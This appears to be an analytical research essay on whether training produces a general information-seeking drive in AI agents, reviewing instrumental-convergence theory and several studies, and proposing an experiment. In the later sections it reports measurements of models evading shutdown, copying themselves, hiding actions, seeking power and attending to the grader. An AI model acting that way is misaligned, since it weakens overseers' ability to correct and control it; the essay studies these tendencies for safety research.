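The argument that training gives AI systems a general drive to seek information has four premises:

1. Information helps with most goals.
2. Training on many different tasks therefore often rewards an agent for gathering information.
3. These rewards strengthen a general disposition to gather information, and not just a separate habit for each task.
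4. The disposition persists where gathering information does not pay.

The argument depends on all four. An agent that gathers information in every kind of task, but only when doing so increases its reward, has a skill rather than a drive.

### Why information helps with most goals

The idea that AI systems will have drives goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More money and computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to look for them. Omohundro called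 this an exploration drive. The robot also has a reason to acquire information through better sensors, trading, spying and breaking in.

Omohundro meant this to apply to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said he did not care whether such a system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. An Algorithm Distillation (AD) transformer does not meet that condition, because it takes the actions its source algorithm would probably have taken. If such a network has a drive, it must have it for a different reason.

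The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more limited claim about information. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. He referred to the standard way of calculating that value, which one can write as

V = E[ maxₐ E(U | a, x) ] − maxₐ E(U | a)

where x is what the agent would learn, a is an action and U measures how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. The formula compares the best decision made with the information to the best decision made without it. In the game with a prize behind one of three doors, a player with a single try wins a third of the time. A reliable hint raises that to certainty, so V is 2/3. If the player already knows where the prize is, V is 0.

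Bostrom noted that V is never negative in such models, and that information has no value if it cannot affect any decision. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, so an agent may prefer less of it, particularly if it can rely on expert advice. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

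Different goals also require different information. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites recent philosophical work arguing that agents with different goals may well pursue different intermediate strategies. A chess robot benefits from opening books and a delivery robot from street maps. Both gather information, but they may share no behaviour that training could strengthen. So even if information helps with nearly every goal, training may never produce a general disposition to seek it.

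This part of the argument counts against persistence. *Instrumental convergence* uses the example of buying a plane ticket to travel. An agent that plans trips does not need a separate part that buys tickets, and certainly not one that buys them without checking whether there is a trip to make. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for a similar reason. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

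The drives that Omohundro and Bostrom described are therefore subgoals that an agent works out from its goal, and a competent agent would abandon them once they stopped helping. Arguing that such a subgoal becomes a disposition that persists even when it no longer helps requires a claim about what training does to a network.

### How a useful habit could become a drive

The main rule of thumb in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is that, other things being equal, a network is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. In the paper's example, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could keep reinforcing this behavior until it becomes a goal of its own. The same reasoning would apply to acquiring information.

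Ngo and colleagues also suggest that networks may favour goals with fewer restrictions because these are simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". By analogy, a rule to seek information is simpler than a rule to seek it only when it could change a later decision.

Whether training would ever correct the simpler rule depends on how often the rule does harm. Suppose that gathering information gains g on a fraction p of the training tasks and costs c on the rest, where it is useless. The average gains per task are

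always gather: p · g − (1 − p) · c

gather only when useful: p · g

The difference is (1 − p) · c. With c = 1 and information useful in half the tasks, an agent gains 0.5 per task by checking first. If information is useful in 99 per cent of tasks, the agent gains only 0.01, which could easily be too small to detect above the noise in training. If information is always useful, training cannot distinguish the two rules, and what the agent does elsewhere depends on how the network generalises.

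So a drive is most likely to develop when exploring nearly always increases reward during training. This is true of many benchmarks for in-context reinforcement learning, since researchers choose tasks with hidden answers to study exploration. A broader range of tasks would give the agent more reasons to gather information, but also more cases where doing so is wasteful. Ngo and colleagues similarly expect wider training to remove many accidental correlations between reward and other features of a task, though some may remain.

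In one experiment that they describe, an agent kept a habit after it had stopped being useful. The agent received rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent still collected many keys, although most of them could no longer open anything. The argument needs this kind of persistence, but the experiment shows it only for collecting keys in one small game, not for a disposition to seek information across many tasks.

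### Assigning the evidence from small agents

Agents trained on returns provide the most direct evidence that training can reward information gathering. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to give up reward on one pull to find out which arm was best, although its training never rewarded the information itself. But training does not always produce this behaviour. Most of Norman and Clune's RL² networks never learned to leave an arm with a guaranteed reward. The second premise therefore holds only when the trial is long enough for information to increase the total reward, and when exploring does not lose the agent too much reward before it has learned to use what it finds.

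The evidence on whether these agents' exploration generalizes is mixed. The language model that Jiang and colleagues trained across several attempts did better than an ordinarily trained one on unfamiliar types of household task. But RL² stopped learning when the good arms of a bandit moved from odd to even positions, and Wang and colleagues' agents did worse on independent arms after training on linked ones. In both cases, the agents had learned to explore in a way that depended on the structure of their training tasks.

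None of these experiments tested whether agents keep exploring when exploration is useless. In theory, an agent trained perfectly on returns would not do this on its training tasks, because the Bayes-optimal policy has no bonus for exploring. If a return-trained agent does have a drive to explore, either its training fell short of the optimum or the drive appears only in situations that training did not cover.

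AD shows that one system can pass exploration on to another without the recipient's exploration being reinforced. It provides no evidence about whether rewards create a general disposition, because the exploration in its data came from UCB's designers or from another agent's training.

AD could also mislead an observer who looked only for persistent exploration, because a faithful copy of UCB1 may still explore in the last round. By that test, the copy looks more like an agent with a drive than a well-trained RL² network does. But the copy's exploration comes from a formula for bandits, and there is no evidence that it would extend to other kinds of task.

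The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) shows that an agent can explore without valuing information. Like a copy of UCB1, it may explore in the last round, but only because it is uncertain which action is best. An ideal DPT would not read the sign in the ten-door game, because reading it yields only information.

Researchers can also give an agent a drive by adding a reward for something other than completing the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an automated search over four generic drives of this kind, which found an added reward that helped agents on the training tasks. On one task outside the search, agents with this reward did better than both agents trained on the task reward alone and agents given a standard reward for novelty. So in this case, a generic drive was useful beyond the tasks used to select it.

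The same drive did harm when the researchers gave the agents a reset action that had not been available during the search. Learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than those without the added reward. The drive clearly persisted after it had stopped helping, but only because the researchers had built it into the reward. The experiment does not show that an agent trained on the task reward alone would develop such a drive.

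### Inheriting a drive by imitation

A model could also acquire a drive by learning to predict agents that have one, even if training never rewards the model for gathering information. People often look things up when they have no use for the answer, and a model trained to predict what people write and do could learn to do the same.

Readers of the AD paper disagreed in 2022 about how much it supports this idea. One took it as further evidence that a generative model can contain an agent, in the sense that a network trained to imitate agents can learn to behave like one. That reader did not think it showed that a model trained only to generate text, or to be a useful tool, would suddenly develop an agent inside it. Another commenter described AD as a proof of concept for a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that carries out optimisation itself, and took this as a sign that current designs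 could easily end up with unintended goals. Someone in the discussion cautioned that this worry usually concerns a network that gives up reward in early episodes to gain more later, and AD provides no evidence of that.

The results suggest that AD's transformer reproduces the behaviour of the recorded learner, including its exploration, but they give no evidence that the transformer has a goal the learner lacked.

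An information drive could belong to the model itself or to the people it predicts, and it helps to keep these cases separate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the risks of using powerful predictive models, similarly separates the possibility that the model is a deceptive agent from the possibility that it honestly predicts humans whose outputs are unsafe.

The difference would show up in behaviour. If the records come from several kinds of agent, an ideal predictor gives each action the probability

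P(a | x) = Σ_Z P(Z | x) · P(a | x, Z)

where x is the context and Z is a kind of agent. Suppose a fifth of the recorded people read every notice they come across, however useless, and the rest never read a useless one. With an empty context, the model reads the first useless notice with probability 0.2. If it does, its context now contains something that only a curious person would do, so it reads every later notice as well. If it does not, it never reads one. Over many runs, the model would be consistently curious in a fifth of them and consistently incurious in the others. A model with a drive of its own would show it in nearly all runs.

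A prompt that describes a curious person would shift the first model much more than the second. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose text they predict, and use those representations to imitate those people. So some of a language model's curious behaviour may depend on the character the prompt suggests.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tests how far prompts can shift a related set of behaviours. The researchers used Qwen3 models of two sizes and ended each prompt with a short text that either encouraged or discouraged strategies such as self-preservation. For the larger instruction-tuned model, the rates of such behaviour under the two texts differed by almost 79 percentage points, and the lower rate was under 3 per cent. It is hard to describe a rate that changes this much as a fixed property of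 the weights.

But that does not rule out a drive in Omohundro's sense. He defined drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them, as an instruction to avoid the behaviour does. The difference was smaller in the base models, at 35 to 42 points, even though they are trained only to predict text. The researchers attribute this to base models being worse at following instructions. A one-line instruction is probably a poor way to change which character a base model predicts, so testing the imitation route would require contexts that establish the character more fully.

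### What language-model training does to related behaviour

Several 2026 studies examine whether reinforcement learning strengthens general strategies in language models. They measure power-seeking or attention to the grader rather than exploration, so they are only indirectly relevant to information drives.

Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from three stages of its later training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checkers. They gave each version the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which covers behaviours such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

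| Training stage | Responses showing the behaviour (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first but then fell well below its starting point, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not steadily strengthen these strategies. In a preliminary test of a 32B model, the rate was also lower at the end of training (22 per cent) than after supervised fine-tuning (36 per cent).

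The early rise is less informative than it looks. Ten of the 16 additional responses appeared after preference training, before any reinforcement learning. The peak is also the highest of 13 intermediate measurements, so chance probably contributed to it. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of responses at the peak, compared with 69 per cent on average.

The later fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks changed from showing the behaviour to not showing it, and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The paper's tests also support a real decline, although its abstract and main text give different p-values. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so if the model reasoned for longer later in training, the limit may have cut off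 some responses before the behaviour appeared.

Even if the decline were certain, it would be weak evidence about information drives. Automatic checkers suit tasks such as mathematics, where the problem usually contains everything the model needs and there is little to gain from looking for more. The argument's second premise does not hold for such tasks, so the argument does not predict that this training would produce a drive. The same measurements on a model trained to explore unfamiliar environments would be a better test. There is also no matched model that learned the same tasks by imitation, so it is hard to separate the effect of rewards from that of more training.

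A disposition towards one kind of information might be more likely to develop. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because paying attention to the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. This applies Ngo and colleagues' argument about consistent correlation to the grader. The paper cites earlier findings that reasoning about the grader increased during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. To test the hypothesis, the paper compares four versions of o3 from the same training run, all without safety training, and measures how much each model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Such a disposition could cover many tasks and be useful in all of them, so finding it would support generality without establishing persistence.

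The benchmark in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of persistence in deployed language models. Seven frontier models administered a simulated Linux computer, and the benchmark compared what each model acquired with the minimum its tasks required. Anything beyond that minimum could count as power-seeking, including gathering unnecessary information. Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model, after a correction based on human judgements. The method detected power-seeking every time prompts explicitly asked for it.

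These low rates are evidence against a strong drive to collect information in that setting, though not against a weak one. The overall figures combine several kinds of behaviour, and judges often cannot tell exactly what a task requires. Looking around a computer before changing anything is usually sensible, so a mild preference for more information could easily look like caution. The results also do not show which part of a model's training is responsible for the behaviour, because the developers used both imitation and rewards.

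### Does the origin matter?

How an agent learned to explore matters for safety because it helps to predict what the agent will do in situations that researchers haven't tested, and they can test only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. In the odd-even bandit, for instance, knowing that AD had copied UCB would have suggested that AD would cope better than RL² when the good arms changed places. The origin doesn't matter for behaviour that researchers have already observed. If two agents both read files that they don't need, it makes no difference to the owner of the files how they learned to do it.

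Knowing only whether an agent learned by imitation or from returns is of limited use, though, because an agent that copied a different source might have failed. Knowing what the source or the reward favoured is more useful.

Another objection is that training on returns may produce only narrow habits. A network can earn its rewards by learning to read signs in door games and maps in mazes without connecting the two. The results so far do not exclude this. They also show that rewards can reduce exploration, as when training made the larger model in *When Greedy Wins* greedier. The case for a general disposition assumes that a network trained on enough different tasks will learn one broad rule more easily than many narrow ones. That is plausible for large networks, which generalise widely in other respects. For example, Ngo and colleagues note that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions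 in English and then also followed them in French.

Current language models learn from human text, demonstrations and rewards, so nobody can classify such a model's exploration as a whole as imitated or outcome-driven. The distinction can still be useful, because researchers can ask how much each stage of training adds by testing the model before and after that stage, as Alparslan and colleagues did for other behaviours. This method does not remove the effect of pretraining, and a later stage may work by strengthening a disposition that the model first learned from people. In that case imitation would have supplied the drive and rewards would have made it stronger, so both accounts would be partly right.

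### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would compare agents that explore equally well in training but learned to explore in different ways. Researchers could train one network on its returns in several families of tasks, such as door games with signs, bandits with an informative arm and mazes with maps. They could then train a second network of the same design to predict the first one's actions. The first network can output an action for any history, so the copy could train on its own histories and learn to recover from its own mistakes. Both should then earn the same returns and gather information equally often, although only the original would have been rewarded for it. A DPT could be a third comparison in tasks that do not require purely informative actions.

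The researchers would also need two sets of training tasks. Information would always be useful in the first set. In the second, it would be useless in half the tasks, and a visible cue, such as the correct door standing open, would mark those tasks. If the calculation about the two rules is correct, training on the first set should be more likely to produce a drive.

The tests would then remove the benefit of exploring in three ways:

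- Information becomes useless because the agent can already see the right door.
- Information becomes too costly. Searching ten doors wastes 4.5 rounds on average, so reading a sign that takes six rounds loses reward.
- Nothing in the game gives a reward any more, and the agent can tell.

In the last case exploring has no downside either, so an agent with no drive might read the sign as readily as do anything else. A blank sign beside the real one would distinguish this agent from one that seeks information, which should prefer the real sign, while an agent acting at random should choose both equally often. How often an agent reads the blank sign would also show how much of its reading is due to randomness left over from training.

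Before interpreting any of this, the researchers would have to check that the agent understands the cue. An agent that reads the sign before walking to the open door may not have learned what an open door means. If it goes straight to the open door in most games, it has understood the cue, and the games where it still reads the sign are harder to explain as confusion.

The costly case also allows a measurement. Let V be the number of rounds that the information would save and c* the highest price in rounds at which the agent still reads the sign. The excess is

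d = c* − V

An agent that treats information purely as a means has d = 0. One that gives up six rounds to avoid wasting an average of 4.5 has an excess, d, of at least 1.5. A positive d in a single game could still come from a habit or a miscalculation. A drive would produce a positive d in many games, including some from a family that the agent never saw in training.

The explanations lead to different predictions about three situations. The unfamiliar map in the table comes from a family of tasks left out of training, and the agent has had a few episodes to discover what the map shows.

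| Explanation for the exploration | Familiar sign, answer already known | Unfamiliar map, useful | Unfamiliar map, useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculated means to reward | Ignores it | Reads it | Ignores it |
| A habit tied to the training tasks | Reads it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| A general drive for information | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Uncertainty about the best action | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

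Copying does not have a row of its own because a copy could show any of these patterns, depending on its source. The important comparison is between the copy and the original. If the original keeps reading useless maps and its copy does not, then training on returns has produced something that copying the recorded actions did not reproduce. If both behave alike, then whether the behaviour was learned from returns or by copying makes little difference once the training behaviour is the same. Both might also read useless maps after training on tasks where information always helped, but ignore them after training on the mixed set. The choice of training tasks would then matter more than the choice between imitation and reward.

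With language models, the researchers could take two copies of one pretrained model and give each copy one of the same two kinds of training. They would have to measure d before and after this training, because the model may already have learned curiosity from human text.
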